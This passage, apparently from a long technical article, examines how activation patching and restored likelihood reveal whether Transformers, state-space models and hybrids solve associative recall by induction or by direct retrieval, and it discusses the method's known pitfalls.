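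The function vectors also explained less on another 16 datasets, which required understanding a passage, for example to judge its sentiment. Steering had erratic effects there and even lowered Qwen's scores. There were already signs in the ordinary scores on these datasets that Mamba-2 was different, since 16 correct examples raised its score only from 34.1 to 34.5, while Llama's rose from 27.7 to 38.1.

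### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax made this kind of comparison to choose the architecture of a commercial product. *MiniMax-01* (January 2025) reports its tests of lightning attention, a fast implementation of linear attention. Models with only lightning attention did about as well as Transformers on most tests but were poor at finding a sentence in a long text, so the researchers put softmax attention back into every eighth layer. They compared this hybrid with full softmax attention in models of 28 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. The hybrid scored 32.2 against 28.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and 49.5 against 49.3 on MMLU, a broad exam. It scored slightly lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at 18.5 against 18.8. MiniMax then built a hybrid with 456 billion parameters.

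The hybrids even beat full attention at retrieval. The researchers credited the lightning layers, reasoning that a lightning layer has a larger state than a softmax layer would have if rewritten as a recurrent network. This explanation is doubtful because lightning attention was bad at retrieval on its own, and the comparison of states leaves out the stored tokens that softmax attention goes back to at every step. The softmax layers may have done the retrieving while the lightning layers helped in some other way. We can't tell which explanation is right from scores for whole models.

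For its next main model, M2, MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gives the company's reasons. Sun writes that the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on the leaderboards of the time, but at a larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several pieces of information. Software for linear attention was also less mature, and linear attention was far more sensitive to numerical precision.

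MiniMax also tried a different hybrid for M2, in which some attention was restricted to a sliding window. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports these results from before fine-tuning:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
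| Translation that relies on material in the prompt (into English) | 60.0 | 45.0 |

These two designs score the same on the standard benchmarks and on the shorter text but differently on the longer text, much like the two procedures in the recall example.

A defender of scores can fairly cite this whole episode, since harder behavioural tests exposed the weakness of both hybrids without anyone inspecting activations. The post reports internal analysis only for the sliding-window models, which MiniMax had made by continuing to train an existing model. According to Sun, induction heads and other heads that retrieve from distant text had already formed early in pretraining, and further training could hardly change them. This explains why so much extra training didn't close the gap. It also suggests leaving full attention in those heads, but Sun says it is nearly impossible to find them all.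 The post gives no numbers for this analysis, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence was.

MiniMax later moved away from full attention again. Its M3 model uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. MiniMax says this preserves quality with a small fraction of the computation.

A better argument for internal measurement comes from what happened after tests showed that the first hybrid had trouble with multi-hop reasoning. Sun doesn't say what caused the trouble. The model could have been failing to retrieve facts, failing to combine them, or losing accuracy to rounding, and a low score looks much the same in each case. Rounding is a real risk with lightning attention. MiniMax had run into serious precision problems during the reinforcement learning of M1, another model that used it. The team wrote new tests for multi-hop reasoning and adjusted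 the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun admits that they didn't know whether the match would hold at a larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

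## Restored likelihood and what it showed on associative recall

Associative recall poses a smaller version of the problem MiniMax had with its first hybrid. A model that answers 3 when the query is C must have connected the two somewhere, but its accuracy doesn't show where. Aryaman Arora and colleagues looked for the connection by corrupting the input, restoring a single vector inside the model, and checking whether this brought back the right answer.

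### Three runs of one model

Take the earlier example, in which the right answer is 3:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The measurement needs three runs of the same trained model.

1. The original run. The model reads the text. The researcher records the probability it gives to 3 and saves the vectors it computes along the way.
2. The corrupted run. The researcher replaces the first C with another key, say K, so that the text becomes A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C. The final C now has no match, and the probability of 3 drops.
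3. The restored run. The model reads the corrupted text again, but at one layer and one token the researcher overwrites its vector with the one saved from the original run. The model then carries on as usual from there.

The restored likelihood is the probability of 3 in the third run. It returns to its original level if the restored vector contains the information the model needs about the key, and otherwise stays about where the corruption left it. The researcher then repeats the third run with a different vector and averages the results over many texts.

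The overwriting step is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as running a model on a base input while fixing some of its internal variables at the values they would have had on a source input. Here the corrupted text is the base and the original text is the source.

Activation patching has many names, including causal tracing and resample ablation, and can be done in two directions (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Denoising puts an original activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into an original run to test whether the original activation was necessary. Restored likelihood comes from denoising, so a high value means that the vector was sufficient, given everything that the corruption had left intact.

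Changing only one token limits the test to the information that token carries. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where it handles the language. Setting an activation to zero would disturb both. In the recall task, the two texts differ only in the key, so the measurement tracks the key's identity. If the researcher changed the 3 instead, the measurement would track the answer.

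### How to read the three positions

Aryaman Arora and colleagues intervened at the input and output of each layer, and of the sequence mixer and MLP inside it. Their main results come from the boundary between the layers of a two-layer model. This is a good place to look because an SSM's running state stays inside its own layer, so the second layer receives information about the text only through the vectors that the first layer passes up, one for each token. Changing one key can therefore affect the second layer only by changing one or more of those vectors.

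At the two ends of the network the result is known in advance:

| Vector put back | Before the first layer | Between the layers | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key (the first C) | Full recovery | Depends on the model | No effect |
| Value (the 3) | No effect | Depends on the model | No effect |
| Query (the final C) | No effect | Depends on the model | Full recovery |

Before the first layer, the key's vector is the only one that differs between the two texts, so restoring it undoes the corruption. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the query's vector alone. The layers therefore have to move the key's identity from the key's position to the query's, and the middle column shows how much of this transfer has happened by the halfway point.

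If the answer comes back when the researcher restores the value, the first layer had already written the key's identity there. Aryaman Arora and colleagues interpret this as induction.

If restoring the query brings the answer back, the vector at the final C contained the 3, or at least enough information to produce it, by the end of the first layer. They read this as direct retrieval by the first layer. If restoring the key brings the answer back, the useful information was still at its original position after the first layer. The second layer had to both connect C with 3 and deliver the answer, so they read this as direct retrieval by the second layer.

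A saved vector reflects everything that earlier components did on the original text. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the circuit can't work without the head, because the neuron's saved value already includes the head's contribution. In the same way, a full recovery at the query shows that the first layer completed the computation, but it may have taken several steps.

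### The attribution score

Raw likelihoods are awkward to compare between models that start from different levels. In version 2 of their paper, from June 2025, Arora and colleagues rescaled them:

attribution score = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that putting the vector back achieved nothing, and a score of 1 means that it undid the corruption completely. Their two-layer Mamba model of width 32 gave the right answer an average probability of 74.4% on the original texts and 3.2% on the corrupted ones. Restoring each vector at the boundary between the layers gave:

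| Vector put back | Restored likelihood | Calculation | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 70.9% | (70.9 − 3.2) / (74.4 − 3.2) | 0.95 |
| Value | 3.1% | (3.1 − 3.2) / (74.4 − 3.2) | 0.00 |
| Query | 3.4% | (3.4 − 3.2) / (74.4 − 3.2) | 0.00 |

In this model, the first layer did almost nothing useful with the key, and the second layer did the retrieval. The score at the value is very slightly negative before rounding. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which applies a similar score to language models that count characters, interprets a negative score as evidence that the component suppresses the right answer. A change of a tenth of a percentage point is too small to support that interpretation here.

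The attribution score can also mislead when a model barely performs the task. DeltaNet at width 16 had an original likelihood of 1.1% and a corrupted likelihood of 0.1%. Restoring the key raised the likelihood to 1.0%, for a score of 0.9. The model almost never finds the answer, yet a score that high looks like strong evidence of a mechanism, so readers need to see the original likelihood beside it.

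The attribution score also depends on the scale used to compute it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, because they vary more smoothly. If restoring some vector had raised the Mamba model's probability from 3.2% to 6.4%, the score computed from probabilities would be only 0.04, whereas the same calculation on log-odds, which behave much like logits, would give 0.16. A score near zero on the probability scale can therefore hide a small contribution. The choice of scale makes little difference to the main results on recall, where nearly every restoration either worked completely or failed completely.

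### Seven architectures on the same task

Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models of seven architectures: Attention (a small Transformer), Based, Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena, H3 and BaseConv. All had the same overall structure, except that Mamba has no MLP. Each text had 32 key-value pairs, then a divider token and one query. The keys and values came from separate sets of tokens, 8,192 in total. The models went through 100,032 training examples 16 times and were trained to predict only the answer to the query.

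The researchers trained every architecture at widths of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256. At each width they tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 and kept the best model. One such experiment took about 200 training runs, each lasting half an hour to five hours.

A fair comparison requires a sweep over learning rates, because a researcher who tries only a few can easily mistake a badly tuned SSM for one that cannot do the task. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 runs on recall and copying. Attention learned multi-query recall over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba's accuracy was close to zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect in a narrow window that the coarser grid in *Zoology* could miss.

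These are the results at width 256 for the four architectures that did well, with the restored vector at the boundary between the layers:

| Architecture | Original | Corrupted | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
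| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The corrupted likelihoods are above zero because a model can still guess. Picking at random among the 32 values in the text would give each value a likelihood of 3.1%, and three of the four models are slightly above that.

In every row, one position restores essentially all of the original likelihood and the other two restore almost none. That position is the value for Attention and Based, and the query for Mamba and DeltaNet. Aryaman Arora and colleagues concluded that Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet use direct retrieval. They also classified the much weaker Hyena as using direct retrieval, and judged that H3 and BaseConv had failed to learn the task.

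The grouping does not follow the usual architecture families. Based and DeltaNet both use forms of linear attention, but they are in different groups, and Based is in the same group as the Transformer. Grouping by score alone would also pair some models wrongly. Based at width 32 has a likelihood of 92.0% and Mamba at width 256 has 90.3%, but Based depends on what it stored at the value, while Mamba has the answer at the query after one layer.

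### Two ways to carry out the first step of induction

Attention and Based both store the key at the value token, but they move it there differently. Fu and colleagues had sketched how attention can do this. In the first layer, each token's query vector encodes the previous position and its key vector encodes the token's own position, so each token attends to its predecessor and copies it.

This construction works only if the model has information about positions. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had meant to use position embeddings, which are vectors added to the tokens to mark their places in the text, only for Attention, but a configuration mistake led them to train every architecture with them. This gave them a way to test the requirement by comparing models with and without the embeddings. Without them, Attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62%. The SSMs generally did better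 without them, as one would expect of models that process tokens in order anyway.

Attention weights show the copying more directly. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) graphs which tokens attend to which in small recall models, and in these graphs the first layer copies almost every key to the position of its value. The pattern isn't always this clear. With 4,096 pairs in the text, the value tokens in three training runs put on average 51%, 59% and 100% of their first-layer attention on the preceding key, but all three models solved the task almost perfectly.

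The first layer of Based is a short convolution spanning three tokens. It can mix a key into the value right after it but can't carry anything to a query dozens of tokens away, so it can't retrieve values directly for any but the nearest pairs. This design doesn't determine whether the convolution prepares the pairs or the linear attention in the second layer does everything. The restored likelihoods of 98.5% at the value and 8.3% at the key show that the convolution prepares them.

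### Where the mechanism and the score come apart

The results at other widths test how far the mechanism explains the score. The table gives each model's original likelihood and the position that restored it:

| Width | Attention | Based | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.9% (none) | 21.8% (value) | 6.5% (query) | 1.1% (too low to judge) |
| 32 | 100.0% (value) | 92.0% (value) | 74.4% (key) | 66.7% (query) |
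| 64 | 99.9% (value) | 98.7% (value) | 79.4% (query) | 85.3% (query) |
| 128 | 100.0% (value) | 98.9% (value) | 88.7% (query) | 55.5% (query) |
| 256 | 100.0% (value) | 98.5% (value) | 90.3% (query) | 84.8% (query) |

Based shows the sign of induction even at width 16, where it usually answers incorrectly. Restoring the value brings its likelihood to 21.9%, matching the original. So a model can score low while using the same procedure as a successful one, if it carries out that procedure unreliably.

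Mamba at width 32 is the only model in the table that clearly retrieves only in the second layer, and its likelihood fits the steady rise from 6.5% to 90.3%. DeltaNet drops by 30 points between widths 64 and 128 and then recovers, but the restored position stays the same throughout, so this measurement doesn't reflect whatever went wrong at width 128. Poor training is the most likely explanation, since the model has more memory at width 128 than at 64.

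Aryaman Arora and colleagues connect the grouping with the scores. They cite Jelassi and colleagues for the claim that direct retrieval in an SSM has asymptotically worse capacity than induction, so it falls behind as the amount to remember grows. They write that performance on the task reflects this. That explanation is weak at 32 pairs. Jelassi and colleagues compared models with a fixed state to models whose memory grows with the text. Based uses induction but looks up its answers in a fixed state, and it still reaches 98.5%.

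The task also requires little memory. A token from a set of 8,192 carries at most 13 bits, so the 64 tokens in 32 pairs carry at most 832 bits, which would fit into 26 32-bit numbers. The state of a Mamba layer of width 256 is far larger. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, also found that all the fixed-state designs they tested could solve recall with 32 pairs at width 128, although with only 26 possible values. Mamba's ten-point shortfall at width 256 is therefore more likely to come from training than from a lack of memory capacity.

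Direct retrieval may well fall behind induction on longer lists, as the theory predicts. This experiment used one list length, so it can't show at what length that would begin.

### The same task with one layer

If the labels are right, models that rely on induction should fail when they have only one layer, because induction as measured here needs two. Models that retrieve directly should still succeed.

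Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained one-layer versions of the models. Attention and Based failed to learn the task, but Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy at width 256, compared with 91.25% with two layers. The evaluation used 320 examples, so the difference is 308 correct answers against 292, and another training run might shrink or reverse it. Still, it is further evidence that the two-layer model hadn't reached the limit of what single-layer retrieval can do.

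A one-layer Based model has no linear attention, because Based alternates layer types and starts with a convolution. The model is therefore identical to a one-layer BaseConv. It fails because its convolution covers only three neighbouring tokens, which don't contain the answer. This result doesn't show whether a single layer of linear attention could have learned recall.

The other two results hold up in an independent test. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer models on multi-query recall, with an MLP after the sequence mixer. Attention got 2% right and Mamba got 99%. Widening the attention model, even to 2,048, didn't help, but a two-layer version solved the hardest setting at the smallest width they tried. Okpekpe and Orvieto connect this with theoretical work by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky on what one-layer Transformers can't do. DeltaNet also suited the one-layer setting, learning over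 a much wider range of learning rates than Mamba.

They then gave the one-layer attention model a short convolution and varied where it acted:

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| With a convolution on the query vectors | 2% |
| With a convolution on the key vectors | 99% |
| With a convolution on the value vectors | 99% |
| With a convolution on all three | 99% |

The contrast between attention's key and query vectors makes sense if recall requires a marked entry to look up. A convolution on the key vectors lets the vector at the 3 include the C before it, so the final C can match it directly. A convolution on the query vectors adds only the tokens just before the final C, which have nothing to do with where the answer is. This strongly supports the idea that one-layer attention fails because it lacks the first step of induction. It also shows that the two-layer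 requirement applies to ordinary attention, and that a small addition lets one layer do both steps.

The loss curves are harder to interpret. During training, the one-layer attention model had a sudden bump in its loss, similar to the one that accompanies induction heads in deeper Transformers, but its accuracy didn't improve. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that it was starting to form induction heads but lacked the means to use them. Mamba's loss also had a bump, and Mamba did learn the task, so the bump alone doesn't show which procedure a model is using.

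The one-layer check uses only accuracy. Training Attention and Mamba with one layer and then with two would have been enough to distinguish them without using their activations, so varying the architecture can be as informative as varying the test. But retraining with fewer layers produces a different model. Accuracy at one layer shows that a Mamba layer can do recall alone, not that the first layer does it in a two-layer model, and at width 32 the second layer did it. Nor would the one-layer check have revealed what Based's convolution contributes.

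Aryaman Arora and colleagues also trained models with three layers, and this time restored the output of each layer's sequence mixer at the query to see which layer delivers the answer. In the Mamba models that performed well, it was mostly the first layer, sometimes the last, and never the middle one. In Attention and Based it was mainly the second, as induction requires, though in some models the third also contributed. Accuracy and the division of labour between layers were about the same as with two layers, apart from a large drop in accuracy for Mamba at width 32, which the researchers think may be a failure of training.

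All these interventions treat a sequence mixer as a single unit, so they can't separate the contributions of Mamba's short convolution, SSM and gate. Boesch and Wee similarly object to comparing whole architectures by their recall scores, because such comparisons change several ingredients at once. In June 2025, Aryaman Arora and colleagues did not intervene on the parts inside a mixer, because the optimised code gave no access to the intermediate values. They revised their account of Mamba in January 2026, after switching to a slower implementation that exposed those values.

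## The case against reading mechanisms off such measurements

A restored likelihood of 98.5% was measured on one model, with one way of corrupting the text and one set of examples. "Induction" is an interpretation of that result, and sceptics doubt that the result supports it for two reasons. The number might have been different under other reasonable experimental choices, and several incompatible mechanisms might explain it. Careful practice can answer most of the complaints about experimental choices, but the problem of incompatible mechanisms is harder to resolve.

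### Which token to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that patching experiments on the same model can pick out different components depending on the corruption and the metric. They recommended replacing tokens with other tokens rather than adding random noise to the model's vectors. Aryaman Arora and colleagues replace a token, but a researcher still has to decide which token to replace and what to replace it with.

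*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses three replacements for a single prompt, which asks for the number of a's in "apple". One changes the word to "ada", another changes the letter to p, and the last changes both. As with the Colosseum prompts, each replacement traces different information, so the maps may differ.

The choice can also change the score of a mechanism that stays the same. Take the text A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C and an idealised Transformer that uses induction. In the recall experiments, the corrupted key left the final C with no match. Suppose a researcher swaps C and F instead:

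A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C

The right answer for this text is 9, and after the first layer the vector at the 9 encodes "after C". If the researcher restores the vector at the 3, that vector also encodes "after C". The final C then matches both equally well, so the model gives 3 and 9 a probability of about a half each. The attribution score at the value drops from 1 to about 0.5, although the model still works in exactly the same way.

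Both scores are expected from induction, so the example doesn't discredit the method. But it means that a researcher should work out beforehand the expected score for each mechanism under each corruption, and that scores from papers with different corruptions aren't comparable.

Sometimes a model can still partly predict the answer after the input is corrupted. Aryaman Arora and colleagues also tested a version of recall in which a random grammar generates the text, so some key-value pairings are more common than others. Their models had memorised the common pairings and still gave the right answer a probability well above zero after the key had changed, so restoration on this task measures only what the model adds to that guess.

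### Probability, logit difference and accuracy

Researchers also have to choose how to measure recovery. Many use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. With the swapped text, the natural wrong answer is 9. Here is an invented example with three possible answers, in which a researcher restores either vector X or vector Y:

| Run | Logits of 3, 9 and 2 | Logit difference (3 minus 9) | Probability of 3 | Top answer |
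|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 99.5% | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0, 6, 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 9 |
| X restored | 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Y restored | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.5 | 50.6% | 3 |

Rescaled as attribution scores, the recoveries are:

| Vector restored | By logit difference | By probability | By accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Y | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1 |

X and Y look almost equally important by logit difference. By probability, X has almost no effect and Y has half the full effect, while by accuracy Y has the full effect. X stopped the model from answering 9 but made it answer 2 instead, which the logit difference can't detect because it compares only 3 with 9. Y made the correct answer, 3, the most likely one, but left the model's output uncertain.

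*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right answer's logit with the average logit of all the options, because some components help mainly by making wrong answers less likely. *Beyond Patching* (2026) warns that raw logits can mislead when neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary take up probability, or when the candidate answers' total probability differs between prompts. It therefore also uses the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1.

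The safest response is to report several metrics. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference and the log-probabilities of both answers for 160 pairs of prompts, and patches in both directions. It counts an effect as significant if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, but does not correct for testing many layers. The model has 36 layers, so about two could appear significant by chance even if none mattered.

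These disagreements mostly concern partial effects, so they matter little for the main recall results.

### Restoring against removing

Restored likelihood shows that a vector is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. In Based, for example, the key and the query each restored almost nothing alone, but they might still be enough together. To test this, a researcher could put a corrupted value vector into an otherwise original run and see whether the answer disappears. This test can also mislead, because a backup component can take over and hide the loss.

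*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, has separate modes for restoring a component, corrupting it and setting it to zero. According to its documentation, zeroing in particular can produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

Restoration can also credit the wrong stage of a process. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose examples contradict each other. Early attention heads register the contradiction and later ones resolve it. Restoring the early heads keeps the contradiction from reaching the later ones, and the right answer returns. The early heads then seem to have resolved the contradiction, when the restoration had removed it.

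*Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching finds where information becomes effective while the model runs, which may not be where the weights that produce the behaviour are. An engineer deciding which part of an architecture to keep needs to know both locations.

### Averages over different routes

A model may solve some texts one way and others another way. Suppose it stores the key at the value on half of them and retrieves directly on the rest. Restoring the value then scores 0.5 on average, and so does restoring the query, as if the model split the work evenly on every text. Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that their weaker SSMs used a mix of the query and key positions, but we can't tell from an average whether the mix was within each text or across texts. This objection doesn't apply to their best models, because an average restoration of nearly 100% is possible only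 if almost every text gives the same result.

The order of averaging matters too. Take two texts:

| | Original | Corrupted | Restored | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Second text | 20% | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| Average likelihoods | 55% | 10% | 15% | 0.11 |

The two scores average 0.5, but the score computed from the average likelihoods is 0.11, because text the model answers confidently counts for more. Papers need to state which they report.

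A better solution is to write texts on which the possible routes lead to different answers. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, did this for questions that take two steps. In one story, the ball belongs to Alice, and the fourteenth fact puts her in the office. The model reads the question about the ball, and the researchers copy the vector at the question's last token into a run on a second story. In the second story, Alice is in the garden, the fourteenth fact puts Bob in the kitchen, and Carol is in the hall.

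The model should shift towards the garden if the copied vector carries the name Alice, towards the kitchen if it carries the position of the fact, and towards the office if it carries the finished answer. None of these accounts predicts a shift towards the hall, so the researchers subtract any change in the hall's logit from the changes in the other three. This removes effects that raise or lower every answer's logit together.

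Just before the last attention layer in the hybrids Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the name had a clearly larger effect than the position did. In the Transformer Qwen2.5, both had an effect, and the two effects were about equal where the name's effect peaked. Scoring only the right answer would not have separated the two effects.

### Activations the model would never produce

Patching a whole vector can show where the model handles a piece of information, but the vector also holds many other things. So researchers often patch only one direction within it, which they find by training a search procedure. Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching such a direction can control a model's output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

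A network can encode a feature of the input without using it. Suppose one of its vectors is (d, s), where d is 1 or −1 depending on the feature and s is always 0. Later layers ignore d. They would respond to a change in s, but s never changes, so the feature has no effect on the output.

Suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, from an input with vector (1, 0) into a run with vector (−1, 0). The difference between the vectors is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This raises s from 0 to 1 and changes the output, so the diagonal appears to be where the model stores the feature. Patching the whole vector would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

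*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would accept. A direction that a model really uses may have a component that later layers ignore, and patching it would then look suspect too. The reply also attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Geiger co-wrote both papers.

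The broader worry about unnatural activations has held up better. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those that three popular intervention methods produce. Every method moved the activations further from the natural ones than natural samples are from each other, even where the intervention had the intended effect on behaviour. They distinguish harmless departures, which involve parts of a vector that the model doesn't use, from pernicious ones, which trigger processing that normally stays inactive.

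Restored likelihood avoids the diagonal problem because it replaces whole vectors and doesn't search for a direction. The same model also produced each inserted vector on a real text. The combination is still unnatural, because in the restored run the vector at the 3 encodes "after C" while the token before it is K, which never happens when the model processes ordinary text. Kale and colleagues also insert only natural activations, but they track how far the rest of the run drifts from normal. That check would be easy to add to the recall experiments.

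### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

Sceptics can also apply the underdetermination argument to internal measurements. If many mechanisms fit the same causal measurements, those measurements can't identify the mechanism any more than a benchmark score can.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

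They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a simple logical step consistent with its activations, and found about 536 on average.

Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose activations matched each algorithm's intermediate values. An algorithm passed if the network gave the output it predicted whenever the researchers swapped those activations between inputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention doesn't by itself show where in a network each variable is.

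Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm method. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few cases on which an explanation could fail. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

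They also consider the pragmatic answer that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer repairing one model. It helps less with a claim that two architectures work differently, because if each has thousands of valid explanations, they might share some.

The claim about recall is easier to defend because it is much less detailed. Aryaman Arora and colleagues claim that the key's identity has reached the value token by the end of the first layer in Attention and Based, without assigning a role to every neuron. Many detailed mechanisms could produce this result, and the claim would hold for all of them. The measurement is good evidence that information about the key is at the value token and that the model uses it, but weaker evidence for the stronger claim that the model runs the induction algorithm.

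### Maps that do the work themselves

The problem is worse when researchers look for an algorithm's variables in combinations of neurons. They train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a vector so that one part of it represents a variable in the algorithm. They swap that part between two runs, reverse the map, and check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which it does.

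*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can align perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof's two main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that every layer can lead to any output. A complicated enough map can then recover the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer, almost regardless of the network's own method.

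Their experiments went beyond the proof to include networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The researchers aligned an algorithm for this task with untrained language models, whose weights were random, and the alignment reached 100% accuracy.

In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs matched, meaning that both pairs were equal or both were unequal. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the vector, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer. The fall disappeared with more flexible maps, so the fall alone did not show where the network keeps the two comparisons.

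There are two good replies. The first is that such maps fail on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tested the sentence task with names that hadn't appeared in the map's training, accuracy was low. The second is that we can allow only linear maps. In the largest model they tested, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only late in the model's training, roughly as the model learned to do the task.

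But the restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. It also describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly non-linear. If recurrent models store variables non-linearly more often than Transformers do, a linear search would miss more in them, and a researcher could mistake a limit of the method for a difference between architectures.

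Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for and found a variable in a language model that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman, a rule no competent English speaker would use. The model has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can connect the two. This is close to the diagonal example, except that the model does use the direction that controls the verb, and may use gender elsewhere.

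The same thing can also happen with a plausible variable. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of its activations that seemed to store this. For 27 + 64, they replaced one coordinate with its value from a sum that needs no carry, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. Swaps like this generally had the predicted effect.

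They then removed both dimensions, and accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. So changing these dimensions could steer the model, but it hardly depended on them. The researchers call this strong evidence but not proof, because networks can compensate for lost parts.

Neither result applies directly to restored likelihood, because whole-vector patching has no map to train. Both apply to the obvious next step, which is searching inside the vector at the value for the exact direction that holds the key.

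### Matching components across architectures

A researcher comparing two Transformers can patch the attention output in the same layer of each. When the architectures differ, the researcher has to decide which components count as the same. Mamba has no counterpart to a Transformer's MLP, and its "sequence mixer" also covers a short convolution and a gate.

Layers are no easier to match. The main recall models all had two layers, but a researcher who matched them by number of weights could give Mamba a different number of layers, and "halfway" would then fall at a different stage of its processing. It also matters how finely one divides Mamba's mixer, as the later revision of the recall study showed.

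The same operation can also affect more of the stored information in one architecture than in another. Replacing one token's vector at the input to an attention layer changes that token's entry in the cache. In Mamba, each token also influences how much of the older state is kept, so replacing its vector may change the information retained about every earlier token.

A count of layers can support opposite conclusions depending on whether it is taken alone or relative to the number of layers available. Kale and colleagues estimated how many attention layers share the work of turning the name into an answer. The estimate was 1.7 to 2.0 in hybrids that alternate attention with recurrent layers, and 2.9 to 8.0 in models with attention in every layer. By count alone, the work looks more concentrated in the hybrids. Relative to the number available, it is more concentrated in the Transformers,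 which used a small part of their attention layers, while the hybrids have few and spread the work over nearly all of them.

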